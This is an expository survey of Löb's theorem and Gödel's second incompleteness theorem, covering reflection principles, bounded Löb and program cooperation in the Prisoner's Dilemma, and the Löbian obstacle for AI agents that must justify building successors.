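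Detlefsen replies that Hilbert did not need T and S to prove the same real statements. In *Hilbert's formalism* (1998), he describes Hilbert's requirement as being that ideal reasoning prove nothing contrary to what real methods can establish, and compares it to a demand that Kant made of reason. This weaker requirement is enough for certifying Π1 sentences. The sentence G, for example, is a truth that someone can learn from T but not from S.

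But the reply does not give the instrumentalist a proof of Con(T) in S. If S includes EA, then a proof of Con(T) in S would yield a proof of G in S, by the argument of the certification procedure. S does not prove G, so it does not prove Con(T). Smoryński's argument therefore does not rule out Detlefsen's weaker aim, but anyone who pursues it has to get Con(T) from outside S.

### Implicit commitment

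Someone who believes T might seem to need no further reason to believe Con(T). Whittle remarks that one would expect us to accept that a theory of sets is consistent if we accept the theory. The more general implicit commitment thesis states that whoever accepts T is committed to Con(T) and to the reflection principle "if T proves φ, then φ", even though T does not prove them. Much of Solomon Feferman's work was on what else a person ought to accept once she has accepted a given theory.

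The disagreement between Kreisel and Tait about finitism depends partly on this thesis. Kreisel's analysis uses reflection principles and gives finitism the strength of PA. Tait limits it to PRA. He holds that a finitist can accept each theorem of PRA but cannot make sense of the claim that everything PRA proves is true, because the general notions of function and proof are not finitary. Walter Dean has similarly argued that a person's reasons for accepting a theory may not be reasons for accepting its reflection principle.

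Someone might accept EA because she trusts induction for bounded formulas and nothing more complex. Uniform reflection for EA's Σ2 theorems yields induction for all Σ1 formulas. If the thesis is right, accepting EA therefore commits her to induction that she deliberately left out. A defender can say that she should have foreseen this, but an opponent can say that her reason for accepting EA was a reason to stop there. Commitment to Con(EA) alone does not raise this problem.

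Whichever side is right, the thesis applies only to people who accept T. Anna accepts PA and only uses A. If she accepted A, the thesis would commit her to Con(A), which A refutes. Since she doesn't accept A, the thesis doesn't commit her to Con(A), and she needs a separate reason to use it as a premise. Her reason is that A is consistent if PA is.

Being committed to a theory's consistency is not evidence that the theory is consistent, even for someone who believes the theory. Frege was committed to the consistency of his system in the same way that Anna is committed to Con(PA), but his system was inconsistent.

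### Taylor's reading of quantifiers

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed reading first-order theories without taking all their quantifiers literally. A sentence of PA with five alternating quantifiers seems to be about something no computer could settle, even with a device that tells it which programs halt. Taylor suggests that, for the purposes of proof, the sentence can be treated as if it were about a much simpler device.

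The device, a consistent guessing oracle, answers questions about programs that output "true" or "false" if they halt. If a program halts, the oracle gives that program's output. If the program never halts, the oracle may give either answer.

Let T be a consistent theory whose sentences are listed in some order. For the first sentence, we ask the oracle about a program that searches for a proof or a refutation of it in T, and outputs "true" if it finds a proof first or "false" if it finds a refutation first. For each later sentence, we add the earlier answers to T as axioms and do the same. Every sentence gets a truth value, and the values never conflict with each other or with T.

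Taylor then describes the oracle's answers in a theory U that has no quantifiers. Its basic propositions state what the oracle answers about particular programs, and its axioms give the outputs of the programs that halt. Each sentence of T translates into a finite but enormous combination of these propositions. T proves a sentence if and only if U proves its translation, and the same holds for sentences combined with "not", "and" and "or".

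One commenter objected that the oracle has little to do with the relation between T and U. The commenter argued that a computer can carry out the translation without the oracle, which is needed only to settle sentences that the theory leaves open and could do that for T directly. Taylor answered that U describes an oracle that produces a model of T. Participants also clarified that a computer can list the axioms of U, but that deciding whether a given proposition is an axiom would require a device that solves the halting problem. A commenter supported Taylor on another point, saying that some consistent guessing oracles are strictly weaker than such a device.

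The reading lets someone who uses T understand its theorems without believing in whatever T seems to describe, but it gives her no reason to think that T is consistent. Since each program has at most one output, the axioms of U cannot contradict each other, even if T is inconsistent. An inconsistent T proves every sentence and U does not, so the translation would no longer match T's theorems with U's.

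The reading also doesn't distinguish theories with true axioms from other consistent theories, since it works for A as well as for PA. A proves that the search for a contradiction in PA halts, and the translation of this theorem correctly describes what an oracle guided by A's proofs would answer. But if PA is consistent, the search never halts, and anyone who wants to know whether to wait for it has to read the quantifier literally.

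## Löb's theorem and the limit on certifying oneself

Anna believes PA, and it would help her if PA could prove that its own Π1 theorems are true. If a colleague then showed her in PA that a PA proof of Goldbach's conjecture exists, she could derive the conjecture in PA without seeing that proof. But by Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if PA proves the conjecture itself.

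Throughout this section, T is a theory that includes EA and has axioms a machine can recognise.

### The derivability conditions

The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about □T. Hilbert and Bernays formulated conditions of this kind in a 1939 textbook, and Löb later simplified them.

- **D1.** If T proves φ, then T proves that T proves φ. In symbols, if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □T φ.
- **D2.** T proves that its theorems are closed under modus ponens. In symbols, T ⊢ □T(φ → ψ) → (□T φ → □T ψ).
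- **D3.** T proves that if T proves φ, then T proves that it does. In symbols, T ⊢ □T φ → □T □T φ.

D1 holds because □T φ is a Σ1 sentence that is true whenever T proves φ, and T proves every true Σ1 sentence. D2 holds because joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and adding ψ as the last line gives a proof of ψ, and T can describe this operation on codes and prove that it works. D3 is D1 turned into a theorem of T, so proving it requires carrying out the argument for D1 inside T. This takes about a dozen pages, according to *The Unprovability of Consistency*.

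Formulas other than provability also satisfy these conditions. The same chapter gives the example "x codes a sentence", which satisfies them because T proves of every sentence that it is one. Löb's theorem obviously holds for this formula. If T proves "if φ is a sentence, then φ", then T proves φ, because it proves that φ is a sentence.

### A sentence about its own provability

The proof also needs a sentence λ that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". More exactly, it needs

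T ⊢ λ ↔ (□T λ → φ).

A sentence can refer to itself by describing how to calculate its own code. It cannot contain the numeral for that code, which would be longer than the sentence. Let D(x) be the formula "if T proves the sentence we get by putting the numeral for x into the formula with code x, then φ". Let d be the code of D(x), and let λ be the sentence D(d). Since D(x) is the formula with code d, putting the numeral for d into it gives D(d), which is λ. So λ is equivalent to "if T proves λ, then φ", and T can prove the equivalence by doing the calculation.

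Yudkowsky's *Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* gives an English version, which describes the result of substituting a quoted clause into itself. The quoted clause corresponds to the number d.

### The proof

Löb's theorem states that if T ⊢ □T φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ. Assume T proves □T φ → φ. Then each line below is a theorem of T, with □T written as □.

1. λ → (□λ → φ), by the construction of λ.
2. □(λ → (□λ → φ)), from line 1 by D1.
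3. □λ → □(□λ → φ), from line 2 by D2.
4. □λ → (□□λ → □φ), from line 3 by D2.
5. □λ → □□λ, by D3.
6. □λ → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ, by assumption.
8. □λ → φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. λ, from line 8, since λ is equivalent to □λ → φ.
10. □λ, from line 9 by D1.
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

The first six lines hold for any φ. They show that a proof of λ would yield a proof of φ, because T could also prove that λ is provable and then apply modus ponens. The proof uses the assumption only at line 7, to get from "φ is provable" to φ.

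The proof of Löb's theorem resembles Curry's paradox, which uses the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose the sentence is true. Then, by what it states, Santa Claus exists. So if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is what the sentence states. It is therefore true, and Santa Claus exists. Replacing "true" with "provable" removes the paradox, because the step from "φ is provable" to φ is no longer automatic and must be assumed. By Löb's theorem, a theory can prove this assumption only for a sentence φ that it also proves.

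Löb answered a question that Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Henkin considered a sentence H for which T proves H ↔ □T H, so that H amounts to "T proves this sentence", and asked whether T proves H. By Löb's theorem it does, because T proves □T H → H.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is a contradiction, ⊥. Con(T) is the sentence ¬□T ⊥, which is logically equivalent to □T ⊥ → ⊥. If T proves Con(T), then T proves ⊥ by Löb's theorem, so no consistent T proves Con(T).

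We can also derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □T φ → φ. Then T + ¬φ proves that T does not prove φ. But T fails to prove φ exactly when T + ¬φ is consistent, so T + ¬φ proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T + ¬φ is therefore inconsistent, and so T proves φ. This derivation shows that a reasoner who vouches for T's proofs of φ is in effect vouching for the consistency of T + ¬φ.

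### Why trusting only Π1 theorems does not help

If T is consistent, it cannot prove its own soundness, or even the weaker claim that its Π1 theorems are true. Over EA, this weaker claim, called Π1 reflection for T, is equivalent to Con(T), which T cannot prove. When Anna uses A, she relies only on its Π1 theorems, so she needs only A's consistency.

Restricting the class of sentences further does not help either. Yudkowsky considers the claim that PA never proves a false sum. One instance is "if PA proves 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5". PA refutes 1 + 2 = 5, so if it proved this instance, it would also prove that 1 + 2 = 5 has no PA proof. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so PA would then prove Con(PA). The same argument applies to any sentence that T refutes, so a consistent T cannot prove its own soundness for a class containing even one such sentence.

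We can't learn anything new from the instances that T proves. If T proves φ, it also proves □T φ → φ, because a conditional with a provable consequent is provable. By Löb's theorem, these are the only instances it proves. For example, if PA leaves Goldbach's conjecture open, it also leaves open the statement "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true."

A stronger theory has the same limit, because the three conditions and Löb's theorem hold for ZFC as well as for EA. ZFC proves Con(PA), but when □ stands for provability in ZFC, it proves □φ → φ only if it also proves φ. Visser and Zoethout (2018) report in *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* that all Σ1-sound theories that interpret EA obey the same general laws about their own provability. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that for PA these laws are just the consequences of D1 to D3 and the sentences □(□φ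 → φ) → □φ, which express Löb's theorem inside the theory.

For each finite set of its axioms, however, PA proves that the set is consistent, as *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (Henk and Pakhomov, 2016) notes. Suppose Anna learns that PA proves Goldbach's conjecture using induction only for Σ3 formulas. Finitely many axioms cover all induction of that kind, so PA proves that this fragment is consistent and hence that its Π1 theorems are true. She can then derive the conjecture in PA from the fact that such a proof exists. She could not do this if she knew only that PA proves the conjecture, with no limit on the induction used. PA proves a separate consistency statement for each finite set of axioms, but not the general statement that all of them are consistent. That statement is equivalent to Con(PA), since any contradiction would use only finitely many axioms.

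Anna can still believe Con(PA), and she may have good reasons to, such as Gentzen's proof. But when she uses it as a premise, she is reasoning in PA + Con(PA) and no longer in PA.

### Four claims about provability

Several claims that are easy to confuse come apart here:

- T proves φ, or T ⊢ φ.
- T proves that it proves φ, or T ⊢ □T φ.
- T proves that a T-proof of φ would guarantee φ, or T ⊢ □T φ → φ.
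- A reasoner may use the rule "once you have proved □T φ, infer φ".

They differ when φ is 0 = 1. For the table, we assume that PA is Σ1-sound and let A be PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent.

| | PA | A |
|---|---|---|
| Proves 0 = 1 | No | No |
| Proves "this theory proves 0 = 1" | No | Yes |
| Proves "if this theory proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" | No | No, and refutes it |
| Yields 0 = 1 if we add the rule | No | Yes |

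The rule, which lets us infer φ once T has proved □φ, is weaker than the conditional □φ → φ. In the proof of Löb's theorem, line 8 combines □λ → □φ with □φ → φ to get □λ → φ. The rule cannot replace this step, because at that point T has not proved □φ, only □λ → □φ.

It also applies only when □T φ is the whole theorem, so it does not permit deleting □ inside a longer sentence. Weaver's *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013) gives an example. PA proves "if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0 = 1", a version of the second incompleteness theorem. Deleting "PA proves" from both halves of the quoted sentence gives "if Con(PA), then 0 = 1", which is false if PA is consistent.

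### The reflection rule

Rohit Parikh studied the rule in 1971. If T is Σ1-sound, the rule adds no theorems. To apply it, we need a proof of □T φ. Since □T φ is a Σ1 sentence and T is Σ1-sound, □T φ is true, which means that T already proves φ. We can therefore replace the step with an ordinary proof of φ, and do the same for each later use of the rule.

The rule can shorten proofs, since the ordinary proof of φ may be enormous even when the proof that it exists is short. Henk and Pakhomov note that for PA the rule makes some proofs much shorter.

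In a theory that is merely consistent, the rule can lead to a contradiction. A proves □A(0 = 1), so one use of the rule gives 0 = 1. Reaching a contradiction may also take more than one use. The theory U, which is PA plus the axiom "PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent", does not prove its own inconsistency if PA is sound. But its axiom amounts to "PA proves that PA is inconsistent", and U proves that it contains PA, so U proves □U □U ⊥. One use of the rule gives □U ⊥, and a second gives ⊥.

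T cannot certify the rule for itself even when the rule is safe. A proof that the rule introduces no contradictions would have to cover the case in which T proves □T ⊥, and so it would have to establish

□T □T ⊥ → □T ⊥.

This has the form □T φ → φ, where φ is □T ⊥. By Löb's theorem, if T proves it, then T also proves □T ⊥, the statement that T is inconsistent. A Σ1-sound theory does not prove that statement. Visser and Zoethout use this argument to show that, for every consistent T extending a weak arithmetic with induction for Σ1 formulas, the weak arithmetic cannot verify that the rule is redundant.

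Anna can therefore use the rule with PA if she believes that PA is Σ1-sound. Her justification is this belief, which PA does not prove.

### Every instance provable, but not the general claim

The reflection rule for single sentences adds nothing to a Σ1-sound theory, but a similar rule for general claims does. Weaver shows this with an argument that Solomon Feferman had used in 1962. Let C(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". Then T proves

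for every n, □T C(n).

The proof, carried out in T, has two cases for any given n. If n does not code a proof of 0 = 1, a finite calculation shows this and can be written out as a proof in T, so T proves C(n). If n does code a proof of 0 = 1, then T is inconsistent and proves every sentence, including C(n).

T proves each instance C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, and it also proves the general statement that it proves them all. However, if T is consistent, it does not prove that they are all true, because "for every n, C(n)" is Con(T).

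In the second case, where some n codes a contradiction, T proves C(n) even though C(n) is false. That T proves every C(n) is therefore no evidence that T is consistent, because an inconsistent theory would prove them too. To infer C(n) from "T proves C(n)", we must rule out the second case, which means assuming Con(T).

For bounded δ, one rule lets us infer that δ(n) holds for every n once we have proved in T that T proves δ(n) for every n. If T is Σ1-sound, this rule leads only to truths. Its premise is a Π2 theorem of T and therefore true, so T does prove each δ(n), and a consistent extension of Q proves no false bounded sentence. But the rule adds theorems, since a single use of it yields Con(T). Applied to A, it yields Con(A), which A refutes.

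Logicians also use rules of this kind to build stronger theories. *The Reduction Property Revisited* (2019) discusses a rule obtained by contraposing a form of the reflection axiom. Once φ is proved, the rule lets one infer a consistency claim about the theory with φ added. Adding this rule for Π2 formulas to EA gives a theory equivalent to PRA.

### Adding Con(T) as an axiom

If T cannot prove Con(T), a reasoner can add it to T as an axiom to get a theory T₁. In T₁ she can accept any Π1 sentence that she learns T proves, as in the certification procedure.

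But she now reasons in T₁, so the same question arises about T₁. Con(T) rules out a contradiction derived from the axioms of T alone, but it leaves open whether one follows when Con(T) is added to them. To trust the Π1 theorems of T₁, she would need Con(T₁), which T₁ does not prove if it is consistent. Adding Con(T₁) gives T₂, which has the same limitation.

When T is Σ1-sound, every theory in this sequence is Σ1-sound too, because each new axiom is a true Π1 sentence. Each theory is strictly stronger than the one before it. In his doctoral thesis, Alan Turing continued such sequences into the infinite ordinals. The first infinite stage combines T, T₁, T₂ and so on into one theory. A machine can still recognise this theory's axioms, so the second incompleteness theorem applies to the theory as well.

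When T is only consistent, adding Con(T) may produce an inconsistent theory, as it does for A. With U, the contradiction comes one stage later. If PA is sound, U₁ = U + Con(U) is consistent. But U proves □U □U ⊥, which amounts to "U + Con(U) is inconsistent". Since U₁ extends U, it proves its own inconsistency, so U₁ + Con(U₁) is inconsistent.

A reasoner cannot avoid the sequence by adding a single axiom which says that T together with that axiom is consistent. The method that produced λ also gives a sentence κ that is equivalent in T to "T + κ is consistent". T + κ then proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, even if every axiom of T is true.

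### Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length

A person or program can only find or check proofs up to some length. Let □n φ mean "φ has a proof in T of at most n characters". For any particular n and φ, T does prove □n φ → φ. There are only finitely many strings of at most n characters. If one is a proof of φ, then T proves φ and hence the conditional. If none is, checking every string can be written out as a proof in T that □n φ is false, and the conditional follows from that.

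So Löb's theorem doesn't stop a reasoner from proving that her short proofs of a given sentence are reliable. But this method may take far longer than the proofs it covers. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) seeks a more efficient method for restricted formulas, in which, for each length n, all the instances follow by short proofs from one reflection sentence.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, asks what happens when a single proof covers all length limits at once. Let p(k) be a formula about a number k, and let f be a computable function that gives the length limit for each k. The theorem states that if

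T ⊢ for every k, □f(k) p(k) → p(k),

then there is a number K such that

T ⊢ for every k > K, p(k).

Here T extends PA or a similar theory, and its proofs can use abbreviations and binary numerals. The function f must also grow fast enough, because a proof about k has to contain k, which takes about log k digits. The argument also has to describe such proofs inside T, and the descriptions may take more characters than the proofs themselves. If they are longer by at most a constant factor, as Critch expects for practical proof systems, it is enough that f(k) eventually exceeds every constant multiple of log k.

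The proof follows the one above while keeping count of characters. Choose a function g that grows faster than log k but leaves enough room below f, and construct a formula λ(k) for which T proves

λ(k) ↔ (□g(k) λ(k) → p(k)).

Suppose λ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. From this proof and a proof that it exists, T can derive p(k). For large k, the whole derivation has fewer than f(k) characters, so the hypothesis gives p(k). This argument is a single proof, of fixed length, that λ(k) holds for all large k. Applying it to a particular k adds about log k characters, so for large k, λ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, and p(k) follows.

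A reasoner therefore cannot gain general self-trust by limiting the length of proofs. Take p(k) to be 0 = 1 for every k. If T proved that, for every k, no proof of at most f(k) characters ends in 0 = 1, then T would prove 0 = 1. A reasoner can certify her proofs up to one fixed length, but if she tries to certify all lengths by one argument, Löb's theorem applies again.

The theorem can also make programs cooperate. Critch considers the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The players are programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBotₖ, looks for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

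FairBotₖ cooperates with a copy of itself when k is large enough. One might expect both searches to fail, since each copy's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, and all of them at first gave the wrong answer or an invalid argument. Let p(k) be "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ". By the design of the program, a proof of p(k) with at most k characters would make p(k) true, and T can prove this for every k at once. That is the hypothesis of the bounded theorem with f(k) = k, so p(k) holds for all large enough k.

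If T is consistent, that alone ensures that an opponent that always halts can't exploit FairBotₖ. If the opponent defects, its run is a finite calculation, so T proves that it defects. Because T is consistent, it then has no proof that the opponent cooperates, so FairBotₖ also defects.

Earlier programs of this kind cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so adding a comment to the code could make them defect. Critch proves that different programs also cooperate if each one cooperates whenever it finds a suitable proof that the other will, and searches longer when the other's code is longer. The proof shows that they cooperate when k is above some threshold, but does not estimate its value.

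## The obstacle for agents that rely on a successor's proofs

Anna can act on PA's theorems because she believes PA, even though PA does not prove that its theorems are true. A program that may act only on what it has proved cannot rely on such a belief. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) considers a program of this kind that can build other programs, and finds that it cannot justify building a successor that uses the same theory and follows the same rule.

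### The tiling model

Suppose a program controls the gates of a reservoir, and its goal G is that water never flows over the dam. The program reasons in a theory T, which includes PA and describes the reservoir accurately. It may perform an action b only after finding a proof in T of b → G, where b also stands for the sentence "the action b is performed".

Searching for these proofs takes time, so the program considers building a successor that searches faster but has the same goal and rule. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call it "tiling" when each agent in a sequence can approve the next in this way. *Seeking Collaborators*, a later call for researchers, describes the problem more broadly as analysing when one agent will choose to modify another. Even a program that doesn't change its own code faces the problem, because its later self is a successor with the same rule.

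Let c be the action of building the successor and switching it on. The parent program needs a proof of c → G, and the natural argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the parent performs c. Then the successor runs and performs some action b.
2. The successor performs b only if it has found a proof in T of b → G, so T proves b → G.
3. Therefore b → G is true.
4. Since the successor performs b, G holds.

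Step 1 assumes that the successor will act. Weaver suggests two ways the parent could prove this. The parent may know that a slow brute-force method works and want the successor to look for an efficient one, or the designers may count a failed exhaustive search as an acceptable outcome. Step 2 follows from the successor's code, and step 4 is elementary logic.

Step 3 is the problem, because it goes from "T proves b → G" to b → G. The parent doesn't know which action the successor will choose, so it needs a proof in T of

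for every action b, □T(b → G) → (b → G).

The Löbian obstacle arises because, by Löb's theorem, T proves one of these conditionals only if it also proves b → G. The parent could therefore use this argument only if T proved that every action open to the successor led to the goal. In that case the successor's rule would be unnecessary, since a successor that opened gates at random would be just as safe.

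The parent can sometimes approve a successor in another way, by calculating which proof the successor will find and checking that proof itself. But this does not help when the successor is valuable because it can find proofs that the parent could not. Fallenstein and Soares consider this case in *Vingean Reflection*, where they ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is.

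### Why the successor's theory has to be weaker

The parent can approve a successor that reasons in a different theory T′, provided T proves that every sentence of the form b → G provable in T′ is true. It is enough for T to prove the full reflection principle for T′.

T′ cannot then be T itself or any extension of T. If T proves reflection for T′, it also proves Con(T′). If T′ extended T, it would prove Con(T′) too, and would be inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The statement that T′ is inconsistent would then be a true Σ1 sentence, so T would prove it and be inconsistent as well. If T is consistent, T′ therefore cannot prove Con(T′), which is a theorem of T.

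For example, let R₁ be PA plus the reflection principle for PA, let R₂ be R₁ plus the reflection principle for R₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in R₃ can approve a successor that reasons in R₂. That successor can approve one that reasons in R₁, which can approve one that reasons in PA. Starting with R₁₀₀ would allow more generations, but each successor would still have to reason in a theory at least one level lower.

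The lost theorems can affect what an agent does. For example, with uniform reflection, R₁ proves the principle about ordinals below ε₀ that Gentzen used to prove Con(PA), but PA does not. If every proof that a plan will work depends on this principle, an agent that uses R₁ may carry out the plan, but its successor that uses PA may not.

A successor with a weaker theory may still have a faster processor, more memory or a better search method, and so find proofs that its parent would not have found in practice. But every proof in PA is also a proof in R₁, so the successor can never justify an action that its parent could not have justified with enough time. In a long line of such self-improving programs, each would search faster than its parent but be able to prove fewer theorems.

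### Acting on the fact that a proof exists

Weaver describes simpler cases in which a machine faces the same difficulty without building a successor that acts. The machine reasons in T, and its designers allow it to take some action once it has proved a sentence φ. For the reservoir program, φ might be "opening gate 3 at noon is safe".

In the case Weaver calls naturalistic trust, the machine builds an assistant to search for proofs in T and report any it finds. The assistant reports that it has proved φ. The machine can infer □T φ from this report, but its licence requires φ itself. The machine can ask for the proof and check it line by line, although it can already prove that the check will succeed.

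In the case of reflective trust, the machine proves □T φ without an assistant. It may have an algorithm that provably writes out a proof of φ, but the proof may be too long for any computer to produce. The machine has then proved that it could in principle meet the condition for acting, but it is still not allowed to act.

The designers can solve both problems by widening the licence so that □T φ permits any action that φ permits. If T is Σ1-sound, the change is harmless, because T then proves □T φ only when it also proves φ. But Anna's theory A, which is not Σ1-sound, proves □A φ for every sentence φ, so a machine that reasons in A could use the wider licence to justify any action.

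If φ is Π1, the designers need only that T does not prove its own inconsistency, which is weaker than Σ1-soundness. Suppose T proves □T φ but φ is false. Then T proves ¬φ and □T ¬φ. Since T proves both □T φ and □T ¬φ, it also proves □T ⊥.

The wider licence does not help with what Weaver calls disjunctive trust, where the machine has proved "φ or □T φ". The licence covers only φ and □T φ, and the machine may be unable to prove either one separately. The disjunction still seems to be enough, since φ is true in the first case and provable in the second.

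For example, let φ be Con(T). Either T is consistent, or it proves everything, including Con(T). This argument can be carried out in T, so T proves "Con(T) or □T Con(T)". If T is Σ1-sound, it proves neither half of this disjunction. Gödel's theorem rules out a proof of Con(T), and □T Con(T) is then a false Σ1 sentence. So if the machine could treat φ as established whenever it proves "φ or □T φ", it could act on the consistency of its own theory.

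Adding □T □T φ and longer sentences of this kind to the licence would not solve the problem, since none of them need follow from the disjunction. Weaver also considers giving the machine a truth predicate, which would let it state and prove that all theorems of T are true. It could then infer φ from "φ or □T φ". But it would be reasoning in a larger theory, and it might learn that φ has a proof in that theory which uses the truth predicate. By Löb's theorem, it cannot in general infer φ from this fact within the larger theory.

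General claims raise a similar problem. As Feferman's example showed, T can prove that it proves every instance of Con(T), but the wider licence still requires a proof of Con(T) or of □T Con(T). Weaver's solution replaces provability in the licence with assertibility.

The reservoir program cannot build its successor under the wider licence either. The program can prove that if it performs c, the successor will perform some action b for which □T(b → G) holds. But this is not a proof of □T(c → G), which the licence requires. Weaver explains that an agent that delegates action has to vouch in advance for every judgement its successor might make, rather than only accept particular results, as it would from an assistant.

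One solution is to have the successor only search for proofs and report them, while the parent operates the gates under the wider licence. Weaver suggests that a self-modifying program could do something similar by restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The drawback is that the original program, or the protected part of it, must approve every action.

### Safety goals as Π1 sentences

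The parent needs to prove less about its successor's theory if the goal is a Π1 sentence. The reservoir program's goal is for the water to stay below the top of the dam at every time t. Suppose the reservoir and the weather follow computable rules, and one can bound in advance the amount of computation needed to find the water level at time t. Then "the water is below the top at time t" can be written as a bounded formula, safe(t), and the goal is the Π1 sentence "for every t, safe(t)".

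The sentence b, that the successor performs a particular action at a particular time, is also bounded. So b → G is equivalent to "for every t, if b, then safe(t)", which is Π1 as well.

Fallenstein (2013) points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that the parent needs only Con(T′) in this case. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world", assuming that "the world is not destroyed before time t" can be written as a bounded formula. If T proves Con(T′), it also proves that the Π1 theorems of T′ are true, by the earlier argument about consistent theories. The successor performs b only if T′ proves b → G, so the parent can conclude that b → G is true and that the water never flows over the dam. This argument is the same for every b, so the parent doesn't need to know which one the successor will choose.

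The parent does not need to accept the successor's axioms either. PA + Con(PA) refutes A's extra axiom but proves that A is consistent, so a parent that reasons in PA + Con(PA) can approve a successor that reasons in A. This successor can prove the false statement that the search for a contradiction in PA halts, but it will never perform an action that lets water over the dam.

The same successor would be unreliable with a different goal. Suppose the goal is that the water eventually reaches a depth of ten metres, which is a Σ1 sentence. The successor could plan to wait until the search for a contradiction in PA halts and then fill the reservoir. A proves that this plan works, but if PA is consistent, the successor will wait forever. To rule out such plans, the parent would have to prove that T′ is right about Σ1 sentences.

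Designers can sometimes avoid this by setting a deadline. "The water reaches ten metres by day 30" is a bounded sentence, and "the water reaches ten metres by day 30 and never flows over the dam" is Π1, so consistency is enough to trust a proof of it. But a goal such as "every request for water is eventually met" is Π2, so designers would have to set a time limit for meeting each request.

All of this concerns the formal sentence G. If T describes the reservoir wrongly, the real dam may overflow even though G is true. The parent's proof that T′ is consistent would not reveal the mistake.

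### A descent through consistency statements

For a Π1 goal, the parent needs to prove only Con(T′), but it still cannot use T as T′ because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T does not prove Con(T).

The parent can again use a sequence of theories. Let C₁ be PA + Con(PA), let C₂ be C₁ + Con(C₁), and so on. An agent that reasons in C₃ can approve a successor that reasons in C₂, which can approve one that reasons in C₁, which can approve one that reasons in PA. At each step, the parent's theory proves that the successor's theory is consistent, which the successor's theory does not prove.

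The agent that reasons in PA can continue for a while if each successor uses a weaker part of PA. For example, PA proves the consistency of the theory with induction only for Σ₁₀₀₀ formulas. That theory proves the consistency of the theory with induction only for Σ₉₉₉ formulas, and so on. The agent can start with any number in place of 1000, but the sequence always ends after finitely many generations. Fallenstein constructs theories for which the sequence never ends.

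A step from C₁ to PA loses less strength than a step from R₁ to PA. C₁ adds only Con(PA) to PA, and Fallenstein notes that C₁ and PA have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength. R₁, unlike C₁ and PA, proves Gentzen's principle for ε₀.

Even this smaller loss can affect safety, because the missing sentences have the same form as safety goals. Suppose someone offers to connect the dam's gates to a computer that searches for a contradiction in PA and, if it finds one, closes them all and causes a flood. An agent that reasons in C₁ can prove that the connection is harmless if nothing else threatens the dam, but an agent that reasons in PA cannot, because it would have to prove Con(PA). The example is artificial, but the agent that reasons in PA has the same difficulty in a more realistic case, when it considers building another agent that reasons in PA.

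### Rogers's argument for a belief outside the proof system

Morgan Rogers argues in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* that the obstacle comes from modelling an agent as only a formal proof system. To use a theory T in the world, an agent also needs what Rogers calls a semantic map, which connects T's formulas with things in its environment. Whether T is sound depends on this map. For example, a chess program whose rules omit castling can reason correctly from its rules and still reach false conclusions about a game.

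No proof in T can guarantee that the map is right. Rogers compares this to Hume's problem of induction, which is that logic alone cannot justify our expectations about the future. People nevertheless reason and act on their conclusions. Rogers concludes that every agent must hold a "metalogical" belief, outside T, that its reasoning is sound for its environment. The agent should be less than certain of this belief and test it against experience. If the belief fails, the agent can revise its theory, its map or the belief itself.

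According to Rogers, the belief that T is sound "immediately dissolves" the obstacle. An agent with this belief can accept a proof in T from any source, for the same reason it accepts its own proofs. It can therefore delegate theorem proving to subordinates with more computing power.

In the comments, Abram Demski objected that this produces a new system T⁺, consisting of T and the belief that T is sound. An agent with this belief can trust others that use T, but still cannot trust itself or others that rely on the same belief. Rogers replied that the subordinate doesn't need to share the belief, because it only has to produce proofs in T.

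Rogers had also claimed that the belief cannot become an axiom, because the enlarged theory would be inconsistent by Löb's theorem. Demski pointed out that this confuses two beliefs. If T is sound, adding the axiom "T is sound" gives another sound theory. The inconsistency comes from an axiom stating that T together with that axiom itself is sound.

Demski's main complaint was that Rogers had not described an agent that behaves differently. An agent could carry a semantic map "in its back pocket", and the proofs in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper would still apply to it. Rogers answered that the agent's reasoning does not change, but that nobody requires it to prove that its map is sound.

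Later in the discussion, Rogers suggested that both agents could hold beliefs that go beyond T but accept only proofs in T. Demski saw a dilemma. If the parent may act on its additional beliefs and the successor may not, the successor is weaker than the parent, as in the descending sequences. If the parent is also restricted to proofs in T, it cannot prove that building the successor is safe.

The two also disagreed about what trust means. Demski took it to mean willingness to rely on another agent for critical tasks. Rogers thought that any definition on which an agent fails to trust itself must be faulty, and that whether a subordinate will act properly on its proofs is a separate problem. Demski later admitted being too stubborn about the definition, and noted that the 2013 paper claims only that Löb's theorem naively seems to present an obstacle.

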